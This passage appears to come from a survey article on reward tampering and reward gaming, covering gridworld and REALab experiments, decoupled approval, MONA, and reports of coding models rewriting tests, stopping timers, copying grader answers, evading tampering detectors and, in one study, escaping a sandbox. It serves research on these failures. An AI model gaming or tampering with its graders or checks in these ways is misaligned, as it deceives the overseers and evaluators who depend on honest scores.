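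If the picture earns reward, the agent has evidence against the hypothesis that reward follows the diamonds. If it fails because an inspector notices, the agent can still suspect that reward follows the inspector's report or the number the inspector enters. Every result is consistent with the hypothesis that the reward is simply the signal that arrives, which is why Cohen and colleagues write that no observation can refute it.

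The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* reports the researchers' conclusion that, under two assumptions, a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would outcompete people for resources such as energy. That claim requires much more than ambiguity in the data, because the agent would also have to be able to win such a competition.

The first premise may fail for many trained systems. The Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* includes the question of whether such systems optimise reward. Reward changes a system's behaviour during training, but the resulting system may not represent reward or try to obtain it. *Clarifying wireheading terminology* makes a similar point, that the reward function need not be the trained policy's final goal. A system that does not seek reward would have no reason to find out where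 its reward came from.

An agent can also be designed so that the fourth premise is false. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* proposes an agent that judges each plan by the worst outcome among the models it finds plausible. In the example above, the worst outcome of trying the picture is r·(n − 1), which is less than the r·n from honest work, so the agent keeps working for any n. The agent must still find the intended hypothesis plausible enough to include among those models. Cohen and colleagues discuss risk aversion as one of several possible ways to avoid the problem, and have concerns about all of them.

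Under this argument, the two kinds of tampering are no longer equally important once designers provide the reward function as a program. An agent that uses current-function optimisation then does not have to infer its scoring rule from the rewards it receives, so the first premise no longer holds for Θ^R. But a program that scores images does not specify whether the images or the diamonds matter, so an agent that knows the whole program can still earn its highest score from a photograph. To reward the diamonds themselves, designers would need belief-based reward and a way to find the diamonds in the agent's model of the world.

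## Tests in simulated environments

When researchers build a tampering route into a simulation, they know where it is and can compare the reward an agent earns with what its designers wanted. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced nine small grid environments that allow this comparison. Each environment trains the agent with a visible reward function and uses a second function, hidden from the agent, to measure how well it did what the designers wanted. One environment lets the agent alter its observations, and another lets it alter itself.

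### A bucket and a flask of whisky

In the tomato-watering world, the agent waters a plant by walking onto it. A watered plant has a 3% chance of drying out at each step, so it lasts about 33 steps on average. The reward at each step is the number of plants that look watered. While the agent stands in one particular cell, a bucket covers its head and makes every plant look watered. The agent's action can then affect its reward through the path A_1 → Θ^O_2 → O_2 → R_2, so using the bucket is reward input tampering. The reward function uses the same view as the agent, so the bucket blinds the agent too, but the agent loses no reward because it can stay in the cell and collect the maximum.

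Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both learned to use the bucket, earning a high observed reward while scoring poorly on the number of plants actually watered. The researchers classed this as reward gaming, which fits the broad sense of the term. They also asked how the agent could tell the bucket from a legitimate solution, such as a switch for a sprinkler. It could learn the difference from experience, since the plants would still look watered after it had used a sprinkler, whereas the dry ones look dry again when it takes off the bucket. But neither algorithm had an incentive to distinguish the two, because the reward depended only on how the plants looked.

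In the whisky-and-gold world, the agent earns 50 for reaching the gold, which ends the episode, and loses 1 per step. A flask of whisky on the direct route is worth another 5, but after drinking it the agent makes 90% of its moves at random. Drinking therefore increases the total reward only if it makes the trip less than five steps longer than walking around the flask.

Drinking the whisky is neither kind of reward tampering, because it changes the agent's policy and leaves the reward function and its input alone. The result still bears on whether an agent plans for changes to itself. Rainbow, which normally uses Q-learning, drank the whisky because Q-learning estimates the value of drinking as if the agent would then walk straight to the gold. When the researchers switched it to SARSA, which learns from the actions the agent actually takes, it avoided the whisky. This contrast depends on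 the details of training, since Rainbow also learned quickly to avoid the whisky when each update used three steps of reward instead of one.

None of the nine boards lets the agent change its reward function, but researchers still use them. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) adapts five and describes the whisky to the agent only as an item worth +5, so the agent has to discover its effect. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses the suite with language models. An agent that learns to avoid the whisky shows some caution about its own policy, but this is weak evidence about whether it would rewrite its reward function.

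### One corruption function for every cause

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, took a more abstract approach. Their corrupt-reward decision process adds a single function to an ordinary MDP. If R^∗(s) is the intended reward in state s, the agent observes

R(s) = C_s(R^∗(s)),

where the corruption function C_s can differ from state to state. In one of their examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reward. In the shower, C_s turns every intended reward into 1. Elsewhere it leaves the reward unchanged.

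The same function describes both the boat that circles in a lagoon and the agent that hijacks its reward channel, so the model does not distinguish gaming from tampering, or reward function tampering from reward input tampering. The corruption in a given state is also fixed in the model, so a modeller would have to include the current reward function in the state to represent an agent that rewrites it.

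If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and any corruption is possible, every policy provably has a worst-case regret, or shortfall from the best policy, at least half that of the worst policy. This is because every world has a mirror world in which the intended reward is 1 − R^∗(s) and the corruption function hides the difference. The agent observes the same things in both worlds, so it acts the same way, and a step worth 0.9 in one is worth 0.1 in the other. More experience can't help the robot tell whether the reward from showering is false and the reward from baking cakes is real, or the reverse.

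Everitt and colleagues assumed that at most q states are corrupt. Even then, an agent that treats its reward only as evidence about the intended reward can do almost as badly as possible, because it may have no way to learn which states are corrupt. The agent can do better if it can learn about a state from elsewhere, for example by asking a person in the kitchen about the shower. If more than 2q states provide reports about the shower, a majority vote gives the right answer, since at most q of the reports can be wrong.

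Without such reports, the agent can optimise less aggressively. A quantilising agent randomly picks one of the states whose observed reward is above a threshold and stays there. The researchers tested this on a small board where one tile showed a reward of 1 but was really worth 0. The board also had one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9, and its empty tiles were worth 0.1. The table gives average rewards over 100 runs of a million steps.

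| Agent | Observed, one goal | Intended, one goal | Observed, four goals | Intended, four goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.923 | 0.009 | 0.924 | 0.009 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.2 | 0.838 | 0.378 | 0.918 | 0.738 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.8 | 0.979 | 0.049 | 0.915 | 0.765 |

With four goals, a designer who saw only the observed reward could barely tell the agents apart. Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile, regardless of the number of goals. The quantilising agents did much better when there were more good tiles, though their results varied greatly between runs because each run depended on a random choice.

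The experiment measures the gap between observed and intended reward, but does not identify what the agent altered to produce it. The table would be the same whether the corrupt tile represented a lagoon that the score overrates or a shower that breaks the sensor.

### Rewards stored in movable blocks

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) makes tampering a physical action. Its agent walks around a simulated three-dimensional world collecting apples, and has no direct reward channel. Instead, a program called the feedback provider calculates the reward and stores it in a register, a pair of blocks whose distance apart along one axis represents a number. The agent learns from this number, which it can change by pushing, carrying or throwing the blocks.

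Suppose the base block is at position 2. To store a reward of 1, the feedback provider puts the other block, called the offset block, at position 3. If the agent pushes the offset block to position 8, the register shows 6, but only until the provider next writes to it. If the agent instead moves the base block to −3, the provider keeps placing the offset block relative to the base block's original position. The register then shows 6 instead of 1, and every later reward is also 5 too high.

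Because this register stores the reward function's output, it belongs at the reward node R_t in a diagram with separate nodes. Moving the offset block overwrites a single reward, while moving the base block has a lasting effect, like a change to Θ^R. Kumar and colleagues argue that corrupting the output at every step is no different from tampering with the function if the agent receives the same numbers. This is true of only some changes to the function. The blocks can add a constant to every reward, but they can't make rocks valuable without changing the value of diamonds. The platform can therefore test whether an agent seeks a larger reward, but not whether it would change what the function rewards.

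REALab also has registers that hold measurements, such as the number of apples collected so far. Only the feedback provider reads these, so moving their blocks is input tampering. Tampering with the two kinds of register can affect reward very differently. In one set-up, the provider calculates each reward as the current score minus the previous one. If the agent permanently adds 5 to the score reading, the difference rises by 5 once and then returns to normal. If it permanently adds 5 to the reward register, it gains 5 at every step. To keep gaining from the score register, it would have to keep moving the blocks further apart.

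How often agents tamper also depends on where the researchers put the blocks. Agents could complete the tasks without noticing that the registers moved, and when the registers were too far from the apples, agents did not explore enough to find out. Because Kumar and colleagues adjusted this distance, tampering rates on the platform don't indicate how common tampering would be elsewhere, though they are useful for comparing training methods.

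### Judging one action while taking another

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, used the platform to test a training method. Instead of rewarding outcomes, a supervisor gives each action an approval score that already accounts for its long-term consequences. The agent therefore needs to maximise only the next score. This alone would not stop it from moving a block to raise that score, so the method also separates the action that the supervisor judges from the action that the agent takes:

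1. The agent observes the state s.
2. It draws an action a from its policy and, separately, a query k from the same policy.
3. It takes the action a, which leads to a new state s′.
4. The supervisor scores the query, and the agent reads δ(s, k) + c_{s′}. Here δ(s, k) is the real approval and c_{s′} is any corruption in the new state.
5. The agent uses this number to make k more or less likely in future.

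The corruption depends on a, but the update changes the probability of k. In the paper's smallest example, a good action has an approval of 1, and a corrupting action has an approval of 0 but adds 10 to the next reading. Suppose the agent chooses each action half the time.

| Method | Average reading for the good action | Average reading for the corrupting action |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor judges the action taken | 1 | 10 |
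| The supervisor judges a separate query | 1 + 5 = 6 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

When the supervisor judges the action taken, the agent learns to corrupt its feedback. With separate queries, the expected corruption of 5 is the same for both, and the good action keeps its lead of 1. For any policy π, the expected update is

E[(δ(s, k) + c_{s′}) ∇log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇log π(k | s)] + E[c_{s′}] · E[∇log π(k | s)].

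The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1, so increasing some must decrease others. Corruption therefore makes learning noisier but does not favour any action.

A version based on Q-learning needs a correction. The agent draws both its queries and its actions from a policy that changes during training, so it asks about the corrupting action most often in periods when it also takes that action. High readings then become associated with that query, although the query did not cause them. To remove this association, the researchers gave larger updates to actions that the agent rarely asked about. In 100 runs of the two-action example, the corrected version preferred the good action more than 80% of the time in 98% of runs. The uncorrected version did so in 15% of runs, and an agent without separate queries did so in none.

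The main test was a REALab task with small apples worth 1 and a large apple worth 10 behind a locked door. Taking the large apple ended the episode, so the best plan was to collect the small ones first. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the number in the feedback register ever differed from the number the provider had written by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average intended return |
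|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure access to the intended reward | 6% | 14.8 |

Even the agent with a secure reward disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, though it gained nothing from it. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched this rate. But much of the improvement over standard training came from approval itself, which reduced tampering from 78% to 18% or 26% before the researchers separated the queries. Approval also gave the agent much better information, because the scores came from a network that had already learned the task with secure rewards. A human supervisor would rarely know the value of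 every action that well.

The tampering detector caught every episode with tampering when the researchers tested it on a standard agent that it had not been trained on. When they used it to penalise an agent during training, the agent learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered without triggering the detector in 46% of episodes.

The measure of tampering covers only the feedback register. If an agent had moved the blocks of a score register, it would have falsified the provider's input. The provider would then have written the wrong number, and the agent would have read that number correctly. The percentages therefore measure corruption of the reward function's output and could miss input tampering.

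In a second task, where the supervisor had learned to disapprove of tampering, separate queries brought no clear benefit. Every approval agent tampered in only 1% to 3% of episodes, compared with 68% for standard training. On 1,000 randomly generated decision problems, however, the decoupled agent always reached at least 80% of the supervisor's return, while the ordinary approval agent did so on only 35% of the problems.

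The proof assumes that corruption adds the same amount to the score of every query. Flipping the weight on rocks would break this assumption, because it would raise the score for pushing rocks but not the score for pushing diamonds. So would an action that persuades the supervisor to approve of that action. Uesato and colleagues consider the assumption too strong for many real settings, and note that it does not strictly hold in REALab either. They suspect that the method can still work if the agent rarely chooses actions that raise their own scores.

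### Blocking the camera

The gridworld in *MONA* has two boxes and requires a longer route to get extra reward. The camera normally ends the episode after the first box enters the hole. To score twice, the agent pushes one box in front of the camera to block its view and then pushes both into the hole, so the early moves lead to reward only later. Each box adds 1 to the reward and each step subtracts 0.01, so the second box increases the total reward if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps.

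The researchers varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised and added an approval score based on a policy that pushes in one box and stops. An agent that optimised one step at a time (the MONA method) did not learn to block the camera, but agents with longer horizons did. When they added noise to the approval score, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, some horizons were long enough for the agent to do the task but too short for it to learn to block the camera.

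The approval agents without separate queries in REALab also had a one-step horizon, yet they tampered in 18% and 26% of episodes. They mostly collected apples, but they grabbed a register when they passed one, because moving a block raised the next score. A short horizon removes the reason to prepare for tampering, but not the reason to tamper when tampering is rewarded immediately. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), which reproduces the experiment, also argues that a short horizon alone is not enough in that case.

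*MONA* presents the camera as a sensor on which the reward function depends. As the reward is written, this isn't quite right, since the function counts boxes correctly and the camera only decides when the episode ends. But ending an episode has the same effect on the total as paying nothing from then on, apart from the small cost per step. A modeller could therefore write the reward as

R_t = G_t · B_t,

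where B_t is 1 when a box enters the hole, and G_t is 1 until the camera has reported a box and 0 afterwards. In this version the camera's report is an input to the reward function. Blocking the lens breaks the relation between a fact, that a box is already in the hole, and the input that should reflect it, so it is input tampering.

The second version matches the designers' intention better, because they relied on the camera to limit the reward to one box. It also leads to a different repair. If the designers applied the original function to the agent's accurate beliefs, the agent would still earn 2, because two boxes are in the hole. If they also replaced G_t with the agent's belief about whether a box was already there, the second box would earn nothing, and blocking the camera would gain the agent nothing. A camera used for supervision is a reward input if the designers count the limit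 it enforces as part of the reward.

### What a test of the remedies would need

None of these experiments trains an agent with current-function optimisation or belief-based reward, the remedies that Everitt and colleagues combined in 2021. The original REALab could not easily test current-function optimisation, because the agent needs a copy of the whole reward function and a pair of blocks holds only one number. Decoupled approval changes which action the feedback reinforces, and MONA changes how far ahead the agent optimises, but neither changes how future states are scored.

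A direct test would need a board where agents can tamper with both the reward function and its inputs, such as one that combines the parameter tiles with the fake diamonds. It would compare agents with neither remedy, each remedy alone, and both, to see whether an agent with only one remedy switches to the kind of tampering that remedy doesn't address, as the theory predicts.

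## Coding agents that alter tests, timers and graders

The researchers who built REALab and the camera gridworld deliberately included ways to tamper. Coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs, also find ways to tamper in ordinary programming tasks, because their code often runs on the same computer as the program that scores it. Researchers usually call all such cheating "reward hacking", whether the agent changed the scoring program, falsified its input or exploited a weak test.

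### From code to reward

Suppose an agent has to speed up a slow program without changing its results. The scoring has four steps:

1. The agent submits its code, C.
2. A test harness, the software that runs the tests, executes the code on some examples and times it.
3. The harness outputs the code's results and its running time, O.
4. A grading script compares the results with the expected answers and calculates the reward, R, which is higher for faster code.

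In the notation of the reward chain, Θ^O stands for the harness with its clock, and Θ^R for the grading script with its expected answers:

R = R(O(C; Θ^O); Θ^R)

If A is the agent's work on the task, three paths lead from it to the reward:

- A → C → O → R
- A → Θ^O → O → R
- A → Θ^R → R

An agent that does the task honestly affects its reward only through C. The same is true of an agent that games the tests by submitting a program that has memorised the expected answers, because the program leaves the harness and the grader unchanged. Resetting the clock is reward input tampering, and rewriting the grading script is reward function tampering.

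Unlike a rock or a diamond, submitted code can act while the harness is scoring it, so the diagram may need arrows from C to Θ^O and Θ^R. An agent that cannot edit the grading script can still submit code that alters the working copy in memory. Locking the file does not prevent this unless the code also runs separately from the grader.

### Sorting the reported cases

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes cheating by several models, mainly OpenAI's o3, on programming tasks METR uses to evaluate AI systems. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* collects further cases, and *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) lists some ways to stop tests from checking an answer. Most of these behaviors have a clear place on the causal influence diagram, but some fit in two places.

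| Behaviour | Closest label | Other possible label |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the evaluator with a stand-in that always reports success | Function tampering | None |
| Preventing the clock from recording the real running time | Input tampering | None |
| Changing the test report so that failures appear as passes | Input tampering | Function tampering, if the reporting code belongs to the grader |
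| Returning an object that counts as equal to anything | Function tampering | Gaming, if the designers accept any object as an answer |
| Overwriting a chess game's starting position with a winning one | Input tampering | Gaming, if the stored position is the game itself |
| Replacing missing software with empty stand-ins until the tests pass | Gaming | Input tampering, if the tests rely on the real software |
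| Hard-coding the values that a test expects | Gaming | None |
| Finding the answer that the grader has already calculated, and returning it | Gaming | None |

Returning an object that equals anything is hard to classify because the text of the grading script stays the same. The script checks whether the answer matches the expected one, but the answer itself defines how the two are compared. If the designers' conditions cover how the script compares answers as well as its text, this is function tampering.

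Edited test files are ambiguous for a different reason. The expected answers belong to Θ^R in the diagram above, but many harnesses compare outputs with those answers themselves and send the grader only a list of passes and failures, which would put the tests in Θ^O. Designers can keep a clean copy of the tests and run it on any submission, so the tests belong with the reward function under the criteria for drawing boundaries.

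An agent that returns the grader's own answer is not tampering, because it only reads that answer. Representing this in the diagram requires an extra arrow from the expected answer to the code, and the fix is to make the answer inaccessible. In one of METR's examples, o3 combined this kind of copying with tampering. Its program searched the computer's memory for the correct result, returned it, and disabled a step that the grader needed to measure the running time, so the program appeared to be correct and almost infinitely fast.

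Designers could rerun suspicious code on the same examples with a fresh grader and a separate clock. Any score that came from replacing the evaluator or stopping the clock would disappear. Hard-coded answers would score as well as before, but new examples would expose them. A lower score on the rerun does not prove tampering, because the agent may have only copied an answer from the original grader that the fresh one doesn't contain.

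### METR's measurements in 2025

METR ran an earlier version of o3 on the HCAST tasks, which measure general ability to work autonomously, and the RE-Bench tasks, which measure ability to do AI research. It found reward hacking in 0.7% of the HCAST runs. Reward hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, which implies a rate of about 30%. On one task, o3 eventually cheated in every run.

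METR suggests that the difference may be because the RE-Bench tasks let the model see the whole scoring function, which the diagram represents as an information link from Θ^R to A. The tampering path can exist without that link, but an agent that cannot see the scoring function is less likely to find a way to change it. METR also notes that RE-Bench is harder and uses different supporting software, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of seeing the scoring code.

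METR also had to look for cheating differently in the two groups of tasks. On RE-Bench, it inspected unusually high scores and then read every run in the three task families where it had found cheating. HCAST caps every score at 1, and many of its tasks are pass or fail, so cheating there does not produce an unusually high score. METR instead asked another language model to flag suspicious HCAST runs and reviewed those by hand. When METR tried both methods on the same runs of an older model, they agreed on two cases, while the high-score method missed two others and the language model missed one. The true rates may therefore be considerably higher.

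METR also tested whether instructions would stop o3 from cheating on a task that involved optimising a program. It ran each version of the prompt 20 times and recorded whether the model's first response described a plan to cheat. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reproduces the results:

| Instruction added to the prompt | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer probably intended | 95% |
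| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the work will support Alzheimer's research | 70% |

With 20 runs, a difference of five percentage points is a single run, so the table does not prove that any instruction made cheating more or less likely. The table still makes misunderstanding of what the user wanted a poor explanation for the cheating. After o3 planned to copy the grader's answer in the speed task, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time.

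METR's definition covers modified tests, stolen answers and other loopholes, so its percentages do not distinguish tampering from gaming. METR also counted runs in which the model tried to read answers that did not exist and had no grader to alter, so the attempt could not have raised the score.

### Scores that train a model and scores that do not

METR says in a footnote that o3 received no reward for its scores in these tests. The scores went to the evaluators, and no later version of the model learned from them. METR takes the cheating as evidence of what o3 had learned in similar tasks during training. A diagram of the test can still include the score as a node, but calling the score the agent's utility assumes that the model acts as if it wanted a high score.

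Tampering with an evaluation mainly misleads people. According to Rogero, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on one set of software tasks more often than any other public model tested on them, and METR did not consider the results a robust measure of the model's abilities. If a model tampers during training, the false score also changes the model, because the training algorithm strengthens the behavior that produced the score.

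An earlier experiment at Anthropic, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison and colleagues, 2024), falls between the two. Its curriculum began with sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and led up to tampering with a reward file. But the file the model edited did not supply the reward in training, so the experiment tested whether a model would go from milder cheating to reward tampering, not what happens once tampering succeeds in training. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* takes the result as some evidence that training a model against easy hacks does not reliably prevent harder ones.

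Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, let the edit change the training signal. They trained two small language models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on programming problems. An answer earned 0.5 if its code compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. The models also had permission to rewrite the test function, though no prompt suggested that they use it. Training went through three phases in both models and with five different random seeds:

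1. For about ten steps, the models often rewrote the tests, but they included checks that their own answers then failed.
2. For roughly the next fifteen steps, they mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success on the harder ones.
3. They then returned to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with statements that always ran without error.

The training algorithm helps explain why the models returned to cheating. It has the model write a group of answers to the same problem and compares each reward r_i with the group's mean μ and standard deviation σ:

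advantage = (r_i − μ)/σ

Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive. Suppose a group contains eight answers that all compile. If seven fail and earn 0.5 each, while one successfully rewrites the tests and earns 3.5, the cheating answer has an advantage of about 2.65. If four of the other seven had solved the problem honestly, they and the cheating answer would each have an advantage of only about 0.77. Training therefore reinforces cheating most strongly when honest answers rarely succeed.

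Wu and Tang's other experiments fit this explanation. Phi-4-mini kept solving easier problems honestly and never went back to rewriting the tests, while Llama, which solved fewer of them, did. When the researchers limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update, both models went back to cheating sooner. *Steering RL training* describes a similar set-up in which a third small model, Qwen3-4B, learned to overwrite its test function within about 80 to 100 steps in every observed run. In evaluation, it did so 79% of the time.

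These are clear cases of reward function tampering during training, though the researchers deliberately made the tampering possible. Wu and Tang do not claim that production systems usually give a model write access to its tests, and they note that removing that access is generally simpler than changing how the model learns.

### What models learn from successful cheating

*Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025), another Anthropic study, tested whether learning to cheat on programming tasks changes a model's behaviour elsewhere. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate its rewards, then trained it in real programming environments.

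According to Rogero's summary, learning to reward hack greatly increased deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research. Further training on human feedback removed the bad behaviour from casual conversations, but not from more complex tasks. An incentive analysis of the programming tasks alone would not have predicted these increases, because lying in another setting does not increase the reward from a test harness.

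Strictly instructing the model not to hack during training made sabotage and lying more likely, according to The Decoder's headline. The researchers had more success with inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. A model that cheats is then following its instructions, so training does not reinforce disobedience along with the cheating. Rogero says that nobody understands well why this works, and that later research found gaps in it.

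In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) tested a much larger model. They trained an early version of a model the size of Anthropic's Claude Opus in 80 production environments that they knew to be hackable. In simulated security tests, the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, broke out of its restricted environment and attacked other systems to get the answers. In other tests it was ready to interfere with the function that computed its reward. The version from before this training never carried out unauthorised attacks.

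Hacker-Opus seemed well aligned when no grader was apparent, or when bad behaviour would not have earned a high reward. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that it refused to help with a terrorist plot when an ordinary user asked, but that Anthropic could get it to comply by adding a prompt about grading and making a grader clearly visible. The model could therefore pass a standard safety test but fail the same test if it mentioned a score.

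Anthropic chose the 80 environments because they were faulty, so the experiment indicates what poorly checked training could produce, not how Anthropic's released models behave. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* reports that an internal review found reward hacking, broken tasks or incorrect settings in more than 10% of the training environments Anthropic was using. Earlier in 2026, the company had discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after finding signs of reward hacking.

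### What developers count

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, separates three kinds of cheating: altering the test harness or the environment in which code runs, changing tests or expected outputs, and writing code to suit only the visible tests. The third is gaming. The first two are tampering, but they do not correspond neatly to input tampering and function tampering, because changing the harness may alter either how it measures a result (input) or which tests it applies, and therefore the standard itself (function).

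*FrogNano* (2026), which describes the training of a small coding agent, makes a similar division. It counts altering which tests run or how they check an answer as a hack, along with narrow fixes for special cases. Claiming that the tests passed without a successful run is not a hack by itself. The claim misleads the user, but it earns no reward if the grader runs the tests and ignores the agent's claim.

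In its final figures, *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts a run as reward hacking if the agent either hard-codes an answer or modifies the test files, without separating the two. One detector examines the submitted code and another checks the test files for changes, so the two behaviors could be reported separately. A changed test file counts even when the solution is correct. This agrees with the definition of input tampering, which does not require any gain in reward.

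*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 frontier models on tasks where they could skip a check, infer the answer from nearby information or tamper with functions used in the evaluation. Only the last is clearly tampering. Rogero quotes the finding that in 72% of the hacking episodes, the model wrote an explicit rationale in its reasoning, often presenting the exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

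Published rates have fallen for some models. *Reward Hacking*, an online digest of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, gives results for tasks where a model can succeed only by cheating.

| Task and instruction | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Programming, no instruction against hacking | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Programming, told not to hack | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer's graphical interface, neutral instruction | 24.0% | 13.3% |
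| Using a graphical interface, told not to hack | 31.6% | 3.8% |

TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports results from a newer benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated 4.1% of the time. Several models from other companies cheated more than 10% of the time. These percentages are not comparable with those for impossible tasks, where the incentive to cheat is much greater. One overall rate per model also does not show whether tampering, gaming or both declined.

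A falling rate of tampering could also hide a shift towards copied answers. Rogero cites an analysis by the software company Cursor of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a set of programming problems. An automated auditor judged that in 63% of the successful solutions, the model had retrieved a known answer instead of working it out. Retrieving an answer changes no part of the reward process, so checking the grader and the test files would not reveal it.

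Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 places reward hacking and lying in training environments under one heading. For most purposes, developers seem more interested in whether an agent cheated than in which part of the reward process it exploited. But a designer choosing between protecting the clock, isolating the grader and writing better tests needs to know which part the agent exploited.

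### Whether a trained model seeks reward

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner challenges the assumption that training on reward produces an agent that wants reward. As Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues summarise the point in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a model can consistently earn high reward without reasoning about the reward process or having any internal concept of reward. For example, the advantage formula makes a successful rewrite more likely whether the model was trying to raise its score or produced the rewrite by chance.

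Wu and Tang's results give this view some support. They looked for patterns in the models' internal activity that corresponded to taking shortcuts, deception and evaluation awareness. The shortcut pattern tracked the cheating much more closely than the other two. Wu and Tang suggest that the models represented test rewriting mainly as opportunistic shortcut-taking, not as a strategy aimed at an evaluator. But the models were small, and a larger one may represent its grader in more detail.

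Watching a model succeed at its task cannot settle the question, because a model that wants to please its grader and a model that wants to do the job behave identically when the grader rewards good work. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what a model believed about the grader:

1. They made two copies of the same model.
2. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences.
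3. They gave both copies a task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.
4. They compared how often each copy broke the promise.

The models were intermediate versions from a training run of o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Difference |
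|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version mostly did what it believed the grader would reward, even when it believed OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. The researchers also tested harmless style choices, such as which quotation marks to use, on 14 coding evaluations, and the tendency to side with the grader again grew during training. When the documents said that two other parties disagreed, such as users and developers, the models' preferences changed comparatively little.

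This is a strong reply to the claim that models do not pursue reward at all, but it does not refute Turner's point that pursuing reward is not inevitable. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking if its behaviour depends causally on its beliefs about what a grader rewards. A model could meet this definition because it values approval for its own sake or because it wants approval to avoid being changed, and their measure does not distinguish between these motives. They also treat reward-seeking as able to vary by type of task, so a model might think about graders when it writes code but not in ordinary conversation.

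Training a model to reward hack makes its behaviour depend more on what it believes about the grader. The researchers compared OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with a version that others had trained to reward hack. Changing the models' beliefs about the grader shifted behaviour by an average of 33 percentage points in the original and 86 in the hacking version. Hacker-Opus fits this pattern. Qi and colleagues describe it as seeking reward within the current episode, and they found no evidence that it sought reward beyond the episode, tried to preserve itself or sabotaged research.

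An agent that seeks reward only within an episode has less incentive to tamper than the standard agent in the theory of reward tampering would have if it sought reward over an unlimited future. The episodic agent could gain by replacing its grader during a task, but it would have no reason to preserve the replacement for later tasks.

### What a path predicts about a coding agent

The diagram can support predictions about training without any assumption about what the model wants. If no path runs from the agent's work to the test function, rewriting the tests cannot raise the reward, so training cannot reinforce it for that reason. If the path exists, the advantage calculation suggests when training is likely to find it. In Wu and Tang's set-up, a successful rewrite and an honest solution both earn a reward of 3.5. If p is the chance that an honest attempt succeeds and q the chance that a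 rewrite does, rewriting has the higher expected reward whenever q is larger than p. This becomes more likely as problems get harder, which lowers p, and as the model practises rewriting, which raises q.

This prediction still depends on exploration, because training can reinforce only what the model tries. Both of Wu and Tang's models attempted rewrites from the first step, but a model that never attempted one would not learn to do so, however much reward rewriting would bring.

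Applying the diagram to a trained model requires an assumption about how the model chooses its actions. If a late version of o3 acts on its beliefs about the grader, the grader's verdict can serve as its utility node, and a path to that verdict is a reason to expect tampering. If the model has only learned a habit of looking for shortcuts, it may try them even where no path exists, as o3 did when it searched for answers that METR had never supplied. That search does not prove the habit, since a reward-seeking model with a mistaken belief about the task would do the same. Changing the model's beliefs, as Højmark and colleagues did, is a better way to distinguish the two explanations.

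The theory also predicts that blocking one way to gain reward may lead an agent to use another. Rogero describes similar behavior in coding agents, which tried other commands after the Qwen team blocked certain ones that gave access to GitHub, a website where programmers share code. This evidence is only partly relevant because the agents were switching between ways to find leaked answers. A closer test would protect the grading script, leave the clock exposed, and measure whether agents that used to replace the script began to falsify their running times.
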